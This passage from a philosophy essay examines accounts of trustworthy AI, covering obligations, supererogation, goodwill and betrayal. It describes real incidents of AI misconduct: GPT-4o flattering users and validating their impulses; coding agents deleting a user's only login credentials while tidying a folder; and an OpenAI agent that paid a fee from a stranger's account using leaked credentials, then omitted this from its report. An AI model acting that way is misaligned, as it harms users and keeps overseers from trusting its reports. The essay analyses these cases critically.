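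Kelp and Simion doubt that Nyrup's view deals with the recommender any better than theirs. Nyrup thinks the norms that should govern a practice are roughly those that would best allow it to achieve its social function. Kelp and Simion suggest that the recommender's social function is to recommend watchable content, which it could do perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories. Nyrup foresees a version of this problem, since he thinks many practices partly serve unjust ends. He suggests that one might define social practices as patterns of behaviour that benefit everyone or let people hold each other appropriately accountable. Kelp and Simion reply that YouTube's recommendations might then not be part of a social practice, in which case Nyrup's view would give the recommender no obligations.

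That is a good objection to the definition, because a corrupt practice is still a practice. But Nyrup doesn't need the definition. His view already refers to the norms that *should* govern a practice, so he could accept that practices can be bad and ask what norms they ought to have. He would then need a moral argument about what recommending is supposed to do for people, and he accepts that a finished version of his view would include moral commitments.

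Kelp and Simion also object to bringing in moral norms directly. Hearts and hammers are part of social practices, but moral norms surely don't apply to them. Limiting the norms to things that play human-like roles doesn't help, because factory machines have taken over people's work, and it seems implausible that moral norms apply to those machines.

This depends on what it means for a norm to apply to a machine. If it means the machine has a duty and deserves blame for neglecting it, Kelp and Simion are right. But their account is easiest to defend when a system's "obligations" are standards for working well, and moral considerations can shape such standards. A human welder has to stop if a colleague steps in front of the torch. A robot that takes over the job ought to stop too, and if it doesn't, it is a bad welding robot, however good its seams are. The duty to apologise afterwards need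 not pass to the robot, because a manager can apologise instead.

The objections therefore don't refute Nyrup's main idea, and Nyrup's cases don't refute the view that a trustworthy system is one disposed to meet its obligations. The claim in doubt is that a system's obligations come only from its functions. Giving up that claim would weaken Simion and Kelp's account, because we can learn what a tumour detector is for from its design and history, but we can't learn which norms should govern lending that way.

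### Chatbots that please their users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw the update. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. None of the checks before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it liked it.

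Press reports put more emphasis on keeping users. According to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, the share of users who returned each day and each week had become a key measure of ChatGPT's success. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the newspaper's finding that the team in charge of the chatbot's tone had raised concerns but was overruled when trials showed that users kept coming back. The newspaper also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases cannot show how often the chatbot was the cause.

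Experiments give better evidence, but of milder harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models took a person's side in 51 per cent of cases where readers of an online forum had judged that person to be in the wrong. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those with the approving chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it cannot show how much of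 the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

On Simion and Kelp's account, whether the flattering GPT-4o was trustworthy depends on its function. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that the company designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values, and OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage sycophancy. The update made the chatbot worse by the standard of its design, which is the right result.

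The history of chatbots may give the opposite result. Companies keep making them partly because users come back, and the experiments suggest that people are more inclined to return to a flatterer. If chatbots still exist because they please users, then pleasing users is an etiological function. Simion and Kelp hold that etiological norms override design norms, the rule that let them criticise the flawed tumour detector. By that rule, the flattering version would have been more trustworthy than the one that replaced it.

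Simion and Kelp could reply that people return to chatbots for useful answers and that flattery is a by-product, as a heart's thump is a by-product of pumping blood. They may be right, since the experiments measured only what people said they would do after a short exchange and don't show why chatbots have survived. More recent events also support them. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, that its successor GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds, and that the company faces at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from the older model. Chatbots may now survive partly because they flatter less, in which case avoiding flattery is becoming one of their functions. But an obligation that arises this way comes only after the harm and the lawsuits, too late for the people who were asking GPT-4o for advice in April 2025.

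Nyrup's argument about extra aims also applies to a real case. OpenAI set out to reduce sycophancy and has only partly succeeded. A companion app whose makers wanted only long conversations would not have that aim to fall short of, so it might fulfil all its functions.

On Nyrup's own view, the update was a failure from the first day. Many people were using ChatGPT as an adviser, and, as Cheng and colleagues observe, the purpose of seeking advice is to get a perspective that can challenge one's own. An adviser who always agrees doesn't provide one, even if his clients love him. But ChatGPT has many roles, which makes Nyrup's view harder to apply. Someone who has had a terrible day may want a friend to take her side, and a good friend might leave the criticism until tomorrow. One model may also be unable to be both a good adviser and a good friend. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become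 advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes a 2026 study in *Nature* of five models trained to sound warmer. The warmer models did worse on medical knowledge, among other things, and were more likely to endorse false beliefs.

The two views differ most over a chatbot that only appears to be a friend. In *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, Erickson (2026) describes users who trust a supportive-seeming AI system whose goals conflict with their own, and lists covert advertising among the possible harms. A chatbot might, for example, comfort a lonely man every evening and steer him towards a sponsor's sleeping pills. Suppose its designers intended it to do both, and it does both very well. On Kelp and Simion's account, it fulfils all its functions, so it is hard to deny that it is trustworthy overall, although they could add that nobody should build or use it. On Nyrup's view, it has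 taken on the role of a confidant and so should not secretly be selling him something.

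## Whether doing more than duty requires adds to trustworthiness

Nyrup disputes where an AI system's obligations come from but agrees that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet them. Choi doubts that definition. His two navigation devices are equally disposed to navigate, but only device A has an obligation to. When device B navigates, its act is supererogatory, meaning good but not required. Choi thinks B is at least as trustworthy at navigating as A, and probably more so.

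According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), the word comes from the Latin for paying out more than is due. The philosopher J. O. Urmson's example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the people around him. They will honour him for it, but nobody could have blamed him if he hadn't. On wider definitions, small favours count as supererogation too.

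Choi argues that a real AI system could have a disposition like Device B's. A sufficiently general system could acquire new functions through its interactions, and some of these might help people in need. Suppose a chatbot learns to recognise scam letters and warn people about them. Simion and Kelp derive an AI system's obligations only from its designers' intentions and the history of its kind. Neither yet includes recognising scams, so the warnings are optional. If companies then keep making such chatbots partly because of the warnings, recognising scams becomes an obligation for later copies. On the strict reading of the account, the later copies are highly trustworthy at recognising scams and the first was not trustworthy at it at all, although they all respond to letters in the same way.

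### When nobody is betrayed

Choi anticipates a defence based on Kelp and Simion's earlier work. In their example, Ann usually buys her morning coffee at the local shop but has no obligation to. If she goes elsewhere one day, the owner may be disappointed but isn't entitled to feel betrayed, so Kelp and Simion conclude that her habit has nothing to do with trustworthiness. Similarly, nobody is entitled to feel betrayed when someone withholds an optional kindness. If a disposition matters to trustworthiness only when failing to act on it could entitle someone to feel betrayed, a disposition to do optional kindnesses doesn't matter.

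Choi replies that people can fail to meet some obligations without betraying anyone. A borrower's duty to repay a loan is a directed duty, because she owes it to the lender. But rich people may have a duty to give to the poor even if no poor person has a right to their money. If so, a rich man who gives nothing neglects his duty without betraying anyone. Since Kelp and Simion hold that trustworthiness is about meeting obligations, they can't treat the absence of betrayal as proof that a disposition is irrelevant to it.

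O'Neil (2017) argues in *Betraying Trust* that someone can betray another person's trust only by violating an obligation to that person, and only if they know that the person trusts them. A mechanic who skimps on a car's brakes may betray the owner's trust, but he doesn't betray the trust of a passenger he has never heard of, even though his work is equally untrustworthy for both.

Choi's reply defeats the defence but doesn't show that B is as trustworthy as A. The rich man is also an awkward example, because most people would call him stingy rather than untrustworthy. If they are right, the disposition account counts too many obligations as relevant to trustworthiness, which is a different fault from the one Choi alleges.

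The betrayal test would be a risky defence for Kelp and Simion in any case. If an AI system's obligations are standards for working well, like the standard that a kettle should switch itself off, the system doesn't owe them to anyone. The test would then exclude these obligations too, unless AI systems can betray people, which Kelp and Simion suggest is possible.

### Three theories of supererogation

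Kelp and Simion instead distinguish three theories of supererogation in their published reply to Choi. Anti-supererogationists think every morally good act is a duty, so the soldier only did his duty. Qualified supererogationists accept that some acts go beyond ordinary duty but think a weaker requirement still applies to them. Perhaps the soldier ought to cover the grenade but is excused if he doesn't, or is permitted to disregard the reasons for doing it. Unqualified supererogationists think no requirement applies to him at all, and that his freedom to choose is part of what makes the act valuable.

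On the first two theories, someone who tends to do more than duty requires is more strongly disposed to meet her obligations than someone who doesn't, so she already counts as more trustworthy on the disposition account. Only the unqualified theory could be a problem for that account. Kelp and Simion reject this theory because they want to keep the principle that we ought to promote value. They add that the qualified theory is the most common in the literature, so Choi must first argue for the unqualified one.

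The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which they cite for this, also finds no decisive argument for any of the three theories and considers volunteering especially hard to explain as a duty. If a risky medical experiment needs a subject and it would be wrong to select anyone, a person who steps forward has clearly done more than she had to. The entry also notes that "ought" can recommend as well as require. Someone who tells a friend that she ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition isn't imposing a duty on her. If people ought to promote value only in this recommending sense, good acts can be entirely optional.

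Relying on the first two theories also causes a problem for Kelp and Simion's use of Hawley's sandwich case, in which John's colleague isn't entitled to expect him to bring lunch. Feeding a colleague is good, so if good acts are always at least weakly obligatory, John has some obligation to bring the sandwiches, and the colleague may be entitled to expect them. Kelp and Simion could say that such a weak obligation doesn't entitle anyone to expect anything. But it would then be unclear why meeting it should make John more trustworthy, since they connect both trustworthiness and normative expectations with obligations.

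The theories are also about moral duties, whereas device B's freedom from obligation is not a moral matter. McElwee (2023) argues in *Going above and beyond* that making sense of supererogation outside morality takes an account of what the domain in question requires. Simion and Kelp have such an account for AI systems, based on design and history. If neither B's design nor its history gives it the function of navigating, B has no obligation to navigate, even if every good act is a duty for human beings.

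Kelp and Simion could avoid this result by holding that AI systems, too, ought to promote value. But then YouTube's recommender would presumably have an obligation not to promote conspiracy theories, and they deny that it has one.

### Stickers, fruit and a missing obligation

Kelp and Simion also argue that even if some good acts are entirely optional, it isn't clear that doing them makes anyone more trustworthy. They imagine parents choosing between two nurseries with identical records, except that one gives each child a sticker at the end of the week. The sticker is a fair reason to prefer that nursery, but the two seem equally trustworthy.

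In another version, both nurseries comply with the law, but the second serves more fruit. Kelp and Simion agree that the second nursery is more trustworthy but deny that the extra fruit goes beyond duty, because moral and social norms also require nurseries to feed children well. If the nursery serves more fruit than even those norms require, they think it may no longer seem more trustworthy. Parents might not even prefer a nursery that gives their children too much fruit.

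These examples favour Kelp and Simion, since a sticker is worth very little and an extra apple may be worth nothing. A fairer test needs an extra that is valuable and optional. Suppose two nurseries close at six, when a qualified childminder takes over any children whose parents are late. At one of them, the staff stay another hour without pay because the children find the change upsetting. Some parents would call this nursery more trustworthy. One reason is that people who do so much unasked will probably also do their duty on a difficult day, but that already counts as trustworthiness on the disposition account. If the parents knew that both nurseries were equally dependable in meeting their obligations, it would be more natural to call the one whose staff stay late kinder rather than more trustworthy.

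Kelp and Simion are probably right about nurseries, but they have changed the example. Both nurseries are obliged to look after the children, and one does something extra. Choi's devices A and B do the same task, but only A is obliged to do it. Kelp and Simion's restatement of the objection leaves out this difference in obligation, because it compares two parties who differ only in that one is disposed to go beyond duty.

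A closer comparison is between a paid crossing guard and a retired neighbour who helps children across the road every morning just as dependably, though he never agreed to. The parents would have a complaint against the guard if he stayed in bed one day, but not against the neighbour. Kelp and Simion could say that the neighbour is kind and reliable and that the question of trustworthiness doesn't arise, much as Hawley says of the colleague who might have sent a reminder. But the parents would probably say they trust him with their children. One explanation is that he acquires obligations as soon as he starts to help, since it would be wrong to take a child's hand and then leave her in the middle of the road.

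On Simion and Kelp's account, device B can't acquire an obligation in this way, because a driver who begins to rely on it changes neither its design nor its history. B could acquire one if a system's functions also came from what people use it for, as the proposal about deployment functions holds. B would then have an obligation to navigate whenever someone used it to navigate, so it would no longer be a counterexample. This seems a better answer to Choi than the example of the nurseries, but it requires changing Simion and Kelp's account.

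Choi's further claim, that B is *more* trustworthy than A, is much weaker. Supererogatory acts deserve special credit largely because someone freely chooses to do them for another person's sake, often at some personal sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that governments can act in this way, because impersonal institutions cannot have altruistic intentions. A navigation device deserves this credit no more than a government does. A driver choosing between A and B has reason to care how dependably each navigates, but hardly any reason to prefer the one without the obligation.

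### Agents that do more than anyone asked

With AI agents, doing more than the user asked can be a fault. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four agent products on 500 harmless tasks that an agent could complete without exceeding its permission. In one, a user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two of the files are rubbish, and another holds the only copy of the login details for a working service. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest, but three of the four products also deleted the login details.

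How often the agent overstepped depended heavily on whether the instructions stated what it was allowed to do. Removing that statement raised the share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped from 0 to 17.1 per cent. Its disposition to stay within its permission therefore looked perfect when it could read the limits, but held in only about 83 per cent of runs when it had to infer them.

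Deleting someone's login details isn't supererogatory, because it isn't good and the user hasn't allowed it. These results therefore don't show that genuine extra kindness makes a system less trustworthy. But they do show why it is doubtful that a general tendency to do more than asked counts in an agent's favour. Unless the agent can tell what its user would permit, the same tendency that leads to a welcome favour can also cause a serious loss.

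A case from June 2026 is harder to judge because it did so little damage. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* reports that an internal OpenAI model had to install software on a cryptocurrency's test network. This required a fee in test tokens, which have no real monetary value, and the model had none. After failing to get free tokens, it used publicly known credentials to get into an account and paid the fee from there. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was ethical and concluded that the funds were effectively abandoned and worthless. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes OpenAI's assessment that a model can substitute its own judgement about harm for the account holder's permission.

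The disposition account can explain what went wrong if the agent had two obligations, to finish the job and to stay within its permission, and met only the first. It is harder to say where the second obligation comes from. The designers' intentions are one plausible source, since companies generally want their agents to respect such limits. The history of agents is less helpful, because customers have reason to abandon agents that delete their files but also pay for agents that get things done, and overstepping sometimes gets things done. If that history favoured finishing the job regardless of limits, Simion and Kelp's rule that etiological norms, which come from such a history, override design norms would give the wrong result.

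Customers' preferences also seem to be the wrong explanation for this case, because the account holder wasn't a customer. The agent needed that person's permission even though the tokens were worthless. This looks like a directed duty, although the company may owe it rather than the agent. A principle of promoting value would not explain the duty and might even support what the agent did, since the job got done and apparently nobody lost anything. Nyrup's view explains the verdict more easily. A human contractor must not pay for a job from a stranger's account, however little is in it, and an agent in the contractor's role should meet the same standard.

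An obligation to stay within the task can allow some extra help. Qu and colleagues count an unauthorised action as overeager only if it changes something or reads sensitive information. An agent that tidied the folder and then warned the user that there was no other copy of the login details would have done more than asked without overstepping, and the user could ignore the warning. The OpenAI model left the source of the tokens out of its final report, so its readers had no chance to object, and the company discovered the payment only three months later.

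## Whether trustworthiness needs goodwill and the possibility of betrayal

An AI agent can stay within what its user has permitted without caring about the user. On the disposition account, its trustworthiness depends on how strongly it is disposed to meet its obligations, whatever the reason. Many philosophers of trust think the reason matters. They hold that a trustworthy party is reliable because of something good in its psychology, usually goodwill or a virtuous character, and that it must also be able to betray the people who trust it. Either requirement alone would probably exclude every AI system now in use.

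### Goodwill and virtue

The philosopher Annette Baier observes in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that people can still rely on others after they stop trusting them. If someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers who have to keep buying there may rely on fear of the new security guards to deter other shoppers from doing the same, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful. They may also trust the shopkeeper to want them unharmed. For Baier, only this last attitude is trust, because it is reliance on his goodwill towards them. A blackmailer relies on his victim's fear and a comedian on his audience's reactions, but neither kind of reliance is trust. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had overslept, but he would not have let them down.

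Baier also argues that people take the risk because nobody can look after everything they value without help. Anyone in a position to look after a child can also harm it, and trusting means giving someone this power without expecting ill will. But a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way "however great his good will". So goodwill is not enough even for Baier, since the babysitter must also keep to what the parents entrusted to him. The coding agents that deleted a user's login details while tidying a folder went wrong in much the same way.

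Karen Jones's 1996 account is more demanding. Cogley reports in *Trust and the Trickster Problem* that Jones takes trust to be optimism about someone's goodwill and competence, together with the expectation that the person will be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that we are counting on her". A kind surgeon with shaky hands lacks the competence, and a surgeon who is benevolent towards everyone but gives no weight to the fact that this patient is counting on him does not meet the expectation. Jones later changed her account, but critics of trustworthy AI usually cite the early version.

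Cogley points out that someone can rely on goodwill without trusting. Bernie Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud, might tell a woman that a wonderful deal will collapse without her money. He expects her to help because he is counting on her, so he meets Jones's conditions for trust (or nearly, since Cogley replaces optimism with belief). Yet it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed if she refused. Cogley therefore adds that a truster must believe the other person *owes* them goodwill, as friends and partners do. This brings the goodwill account closer to the obligation account, because a trustworthy person who shows the goodwill they owe is meeting an obligation. The two accounts still disagree about whether a trustworthy party always owes goodwill.

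Nancy Potter holds that trustworthiness requires good character. On her view, as Simion and Kelp describe it, trustworthy people respond to trust in ways that suit their relationship to the truster and their other virtues, such as justice and compassion. In one of Potter's examples, a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties, so he is not trustworthy even though they can rely on him.

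The disposition account can explain part of this. If the employer would mistreat his staff as soon as the law changed, his disposition to treat them properly is weaker than his record suggests. But suppose his fear could never lapse, because he is certain that inspectors are always watching. His disposition might then be as strong as a fair-minded employer's, and the account would imply that the two are equally trustworthy. Many people would still refuse to call the fearful employer trustworthy.

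Simion and Kelp think both requirements are too demanding for AI. They cite Simon Blackburn's remark that people often trust others whose psychology they know little about, supposing only that those others have traits good enough for the job. This shows that people can trust without examining motives, but motives may still matter to trustworthiness, just as a mushroom's chemistry determines whether it is safe to eat even if the person eating it knows no chemistry.

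### Motives that come with a role

*'Trusting-to' and 'Trusting-as'* (Kelsall 2022) offers a better defence of the view that trustworthiness requires no special motives. Kelsall begins with cases that seem to favour Baier. John tells Charlie a secret, believing him to be a close friend. Charlie dislikes John and keeps the secret only because John is rich and well connected. If John found out, he would be hurt and reluctant to trust Charlie again, although the secret is safe. Kelsall also compares Renfield with Van Helsing. Renfield serves Count Dracula out of fear and a desire for immortality, and nothing could weaken these motives. Van Helsing stands by his friends out of affection, but he might desert them in some very unlikely circumstances. If trustworthiness were only reliability, Renfield would be more trustworthy than Van Helsing.

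Kelsall argues that whenever one person trusts another *to* do something, she also trusts him *as* something, such as a friend, a colleague or a stranger. The second relation determines which motives the trusted person needs. John trusts Charlie to keep a secret as a friend, and a friend should keep it out of goodwill. But suppose a Christian vows to help a beggar and does so purely from religious duty. The beggar can know that she feels no goodwill towards him and still trust her, because he trusts her as a Christian. Voters can likewise trust a politician who promises to legalise gay marriage, even though she has never heard of most of them. If she broke the promise, they could complain of betrayal, whatever her motive for making it. Baier's account has difficulty with both cases.

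Kelsall accepts that Renfield is, in one sense, more trustworthy than Van Helsing, because he is less likely to fail as a minion. But he could never be a trustworthy friend, and Kelsall thinks trust between friends is of a better kind. This seems right about Renfield, and about the employer whose fear never lapses. The employer's staff can trust him to follow the rules, but nobody should trust him as an ally.

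The proposal fits Simion and Kelp's view that the relevant tasks depend on the noun, as in "trustworthy babysitter". A trustworthy friend would have an obligation to act out of care, but a trustworthy tumour detector would not. A lonely man who trusts a companion chatbot as a friend therefore has reason to complain if it cannot care about him, while a patient who trusts a detector as a diagnostic instrument has no reason to complain that it feels nothing for her. To accept this, however, Simion and Kelp would have to accept Nyrup's proposal that obligations can come from the role a system plays for somebody, since neither the design nor the history of companion chatbots need include any real caring.

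Kelsall doesn't apply the idea to AI. Kelsall's main example of an account without special motives is Hawley's commitment account. As Kelsall explains it, inanimate objects cannot make commitments on that account, so nobody can trust them. The argument therefore removes one obstacle to trustworthy AI, the lack of goodwill, but leaves another, the question of whether a machine can have obligations.

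### The argument that AI can only be reliable

Several philosophers conclude from accounts like Baier's that "trustworthy AI" makes no sense. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out their reasoning in three steps:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or adheres to moral obligations towards the truster.
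2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The conclusion is that AI systems are neither trustworthy nor, like swindlers, untrustworthy. The concept doesn't apply to them, just as colours don't apply to numbers. Thomas Metzinger, who belonged to the European Commission's expert group on AI, called the group's guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" for this reason.

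In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) lists five conditions for trusting someone: the truster is confident that the other person will do something, believes them competent to do it, is vulnerable if they don't, may then feel betrayed, and expects them to act from the right kind of motive. Ryan thinks AI can meet the first three conditions but not the last two. A passenger may be confident that a self-driving car is competent, and is certainly vulnerable if it fails. But if the right motive is goodwill, a system that feels nothing cannot have it, even if programmers make it imitate emotional reactions. If the right motive is a commitment to the relationship, the trusted party must be someone we can appropriately blame, and AI is not. Some theorists drop both conditions and require only a rational prediction. AI can meet that standard, but Ryan calls this mere reliance.

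*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) makes a similar argument from two cases. Stan, a thief, has noticed that Jane leaves home at nine every Monday, and he relies on her doing so again for his burglary. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, trusts the doctor who has supported him for 15 years to relieve his pain. Hatherley considers two explanations of how Brendan's trust differs from Stan's reliance. One is that Brendan's doctor has the right motives. The philosopher Russell Hardin, who held that trust requires others to take our interests into account because they are ours, said he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton" even if it served his interests. The other explanation is that trusting a doctor gives her a responsibility. If an AI system's wrong diagnosis led to an avoidable death, people would blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital,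 but not the system. Hatherley concludes that saying one trusts an AI is like saying one trusts the sun to rise.

The comparison with the sun goes too far. A detector that misses common tumours is defective, and a patient can say that it should have found hers, whereas nobody could call the sun defective if it failed to rise. The detector therefore falls somewhere between the sun and Brendan's doctor. Ryan accepts that people have "functional expectations" of machines, but he thinks disappointment is the fitting response when a machine fails to meet them. Simion and Kelp count the same expectations as normative and connect them with trust. The two sides agree about how detectors work and what they lack, but disagree about whether an expectation based on a function is enough like one based on a promise. Hatherley's cases of the thief and the doctor don't test this, because neither involves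 anything with a function.

Ryan explicitly limits the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. Many current systems are not narrow, since one model may write software, answer medical questions and act on a user's behalf. That alone doesn't refute the argument, because doing more kinds of task doesn't give a system feelings or make it a proper target of blame. But anyone who applies Ryan's conclusion to today's models has to argue for the second step again, and can't simply point out that the system was built for one job.

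Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, tries to explain why human trust should set the standard for AI, given that people also trust animals and institutions and there might likewise be a distinct kind of trust for AI. Drawing on work by Jones and Thomas Simpson, Al holds that trust and trustworthiness help people overcome their vulnerabilities, and that this requires the trusted party to be able to respond to being trusted. According to Al, animals and institutions can do this but narrow AI systems cannot, so people should direct their trust to those who can respond to it and whom they can hold responsible.

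Al's argument is better than just insisting on human motives, since it gives a reason for its standard and sets it lower than goodwill. A hospital can respond to patients' trust by changing its procedures, whether or not it can feel anything. But the step from reducing vulnerability to requiring a response to trust is weak. A tumour detector reduces a patient's vulnerability to cancer by finding the tumour early, and it needn't know that she exists. Responding to trust is most useful when nobody can specify or test the task in advance. Parents leave a child with a grandmother partly because she will notice what matters when something unexpected happens. The argument is therefore much stronger for an agent with a vague, open-ended job than for a detector with a precise one.

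### Betrayal

A further objection to the disposition account comes from Song, who thinks goodwill is necessary for trustworthiness. In a talk, Song (2024), in *A Network Account of Trustworthy AI*, described the motive for less human-centred accounts: current AI has neither goodwill nor virtues, so an account that requires them cannot cover it. Song would rather keep goodwill and look for it in the people and institutions around the technology, a proposal to which Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, return. The objection is that Simion and Kelp's account implies that AI systems can betray us. Kelp and Simion reconstruct the reasoning, which one can set out like this:

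1. If it is possible to trust something, it is possible for it to betray the truster.
2. If something is trustworthy, it is permissible to trust it.
3. If it is permissible to trust something, it is possible to trust it.
4. On the disposition account, AI systems can be trustworthy.
5. AI systems cannot betray anyone.

The second, third and fourth premises together imply that it is possible to trust AI systems. The first premise then implies that these systems could betray people, which contradicts the fifth. A defender of the disposition account must reject at least one of the first three premises or accept that AI systems can betray people.

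Kelp and Simion reject the second premise with the example of a trustworthy woman whom a practical joker has framed as a crook. People who have seen only the false evidence should not trust her. The example is convincing, but a small change to the argument avoids it. The prank makes it unreasonable for those people to trust the woman, but trusting her is still possible. Her sister, who knows about the prank, trusts her completely, and the woman could betray her. A critic can therefore replace the second and third premises with the claim that whatever is trustworthy is at least possible to trust, and the framed woman is not a counterexample to this. Ryan makes nearly the same claim when he holds that something must be capable of being trusted to be worthy of trust.

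Kelp and Simion also doubt the third premise, asking in a footnote whether it is impermissible to be a round square. If it isn't, something could be permissible but impossible. The repaired argument doesn't mention permissibility, so this doubt doesn't affect it either.

Kelp and Simion next accept that AI can betray us. In the sandwich case, John's colleague isn't entitled to feel betrayed, because no norm required John to bring lunch. Kelp and Simion infer that betrayal depends on a normative expectation. An AI system's function can warrant such an expectation, so a system that fails to do what it should can betray the people who expected it to.

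Such expectations of AI do seem warranted. A patient whose detector missed an obvious tumour can say that it should have found the tumour, not only that she predicted it would. But the sandwich case shows at most that betrayal *requires* a normative expectation, not that failing to meet one is always a betrayal. If it were, a kettle that didn't switch itself off would betray its owner, and a heart that stopped would betray the person it belonged to. O'Neil's condition that a betrayer must know of the other person's trust would exclude the kettle, the heart and the detector.

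Baier's wording leaves room for a compromise, since she writes that those who trust can be betrayed, "or at least let down", and not merely disappointed. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, notes that philosophers use "betrayal" in a somewhat technical sense, because in ordinary speech the word would be an exaggeration for small matters. Kelp and Simion could say that an AI system can let people down by failing to do what it ought to do, without claiming that it can betray them in the full sense. In a story by Herman Tavani, which Ryan retells, a robot chauffeur refuses to drive through a red light although the owner's wife urgently needs to get to hospital. Tavani says that the robot let him down but that it would be unfair to accuse it of betrayal, since its programming left it no choice. The argument no longer threatens the disposition account if its first premise requires only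 that trusted things can let people down in this sense, but if the premise requires that they can betray people in the full sense, the reply from normative expectations fails.

Kelp and Simion add that if machines cannot betray anyone, the first premise implies that people who say they trust their cars are mistaken.

Defenders of the premise needn't accept this, because "trust" may have more than one use, as Faulkner's notion of predictive trust suggested. Zanotti and colleagues observe that in everyday speech one can trust a bathroom scale and rely on a cardiologist. Cogley's example is an airline that "trusts" its passengers have enjoyed their flight, where the word means little more than "hopes" and is a poor basis for a theory of trust. The car is a harder case, because the owner has reasons that concern the car itself, such as its maintenance and its safety test, but she would give the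 same reasons for relying on it. Her way of speaking is compatible with both the disposition account and its rivals, so this reply achieves little.

The last reply uses trust in God as a counterexample to the first premise. Believers surely trust God, as in the official US motto "In God we trust", yet a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good could not betray anyone. If so, trust doesn't require the possibility of betrayal.

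Critics might say that a believer still feels at risk, because she isn't certain that God is as she supposes. But some believers are certain, and it would be odd to say that they stop trusting God when their faith becomes perfect. The reply therefore defeats the premise as it stands. It helps the case for AI less than one might hope, because God's goodness would rule out betrayal, whereas a tumour detector has no will with which to betray anyone. A critic can revise the premise to say that people can trust only beings that have a will, good or bad, which would include God but exclude the detector. However, the revised premise no longer mentions betrayal, and it is very close to the claim that only agents can be trustworthy, which Song's argument was supposed to support. It therefore gives people who doubted that claim no new reason to accept it.

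So the betrayal argument does not refute the disposition account, mainly because of the last reply and the weaker notion of being let down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the first premise as a rule but notes some resistance to it, and the case of God suggests this resistance is justified.

### What people feel when products fail

Finding out whether people feel betrayed by machines might help settle the matter. In *Betrayal aversion* (2003), Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff studied a related reaction, to protectors that cause the very harm they should prevent, such as an air bag that kills a driver. In one task, participants chose between two cars with different air bags. In a serious crash, a driver with the first air bag had a 2 per cent chance of dying from the impact. With the second, the chance was 1 per cent, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the air bag itself would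 kill the driver. Most participants chose the first, even though 200 drivers would die with it in 10,000 such crashes, compared with 101 with the second. When the small extra risk didn't come from the safety device, the preference reversed.

The participants evidently thought death by air bag was especially bad, since they would accept nearly twice the risk to avoid it. But "betrayal" is the researchers' word for this kind of failure. A participant might have been horrified by the idea of a device turning on her, or angry in advance at the manufacturer, without thinking that an air bag can betray anyone. The result also applies only to some failures of AI. A self-driving car that steers into a wall causes harm itself, as the lethal air bag does, whereas a detector that misses a tumour fails to protect the patient from a disease she already has.

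Researchers could test reactions to AI by describing the same missed tumour to everyone and varying only whether a doctor or an AI detector missed it. They would need to ask separately about disappointment and betrayal, and ask whom the feeling was directed at. A patient who feels betrayed after a detector's mistake may be thinking of the hospital that recommended it or the company that advertised it. If people blamed the company whenever they had the option, that would support Ryan and Hatherley. If they still felt wronged by the system itself, even after learning how it worked, the claim that machines cannot betray us would at least need more defence.

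No such result could decide the question alone, because a feeling of betrayal can be unwarranted. If Madoff had raged at a woman for declining to invest, his rage would have been real but unreasonable. Hieronymi therefore treats the link between trust and betrayal as conceptual, not psychological. The same caution applies to experiments on trust, such as Robbins's *Probing the Links Between Trustworthiness, Trust, and Emotion*, which used four survey experiments to compare explanations of why people trust, including goodwill and virtuous dispositions. Such work concerns *perceived* trustworthiness, and a good swindler seems full of goodwill. Ordinary reactions can still show which concept people are using. If, on reflection, nearly everyone applied "trustworthy" to a machine but hardly anyone applied "betrayed", that would be evidence against tying the two words together.

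### Whether usefulness is evidence

Song points out that a goodwill account doesn't permanently rule out trustworthy AI, since future systems might have wills. Kelp and Simion reply that this doesn't help patients who could benefit from diagnostic systems now. An account of trustworthiness should therefore allow for present AI to be trustworthy, so that the account can explain how trusting AI can be rational and perhaps help bring about such trust.

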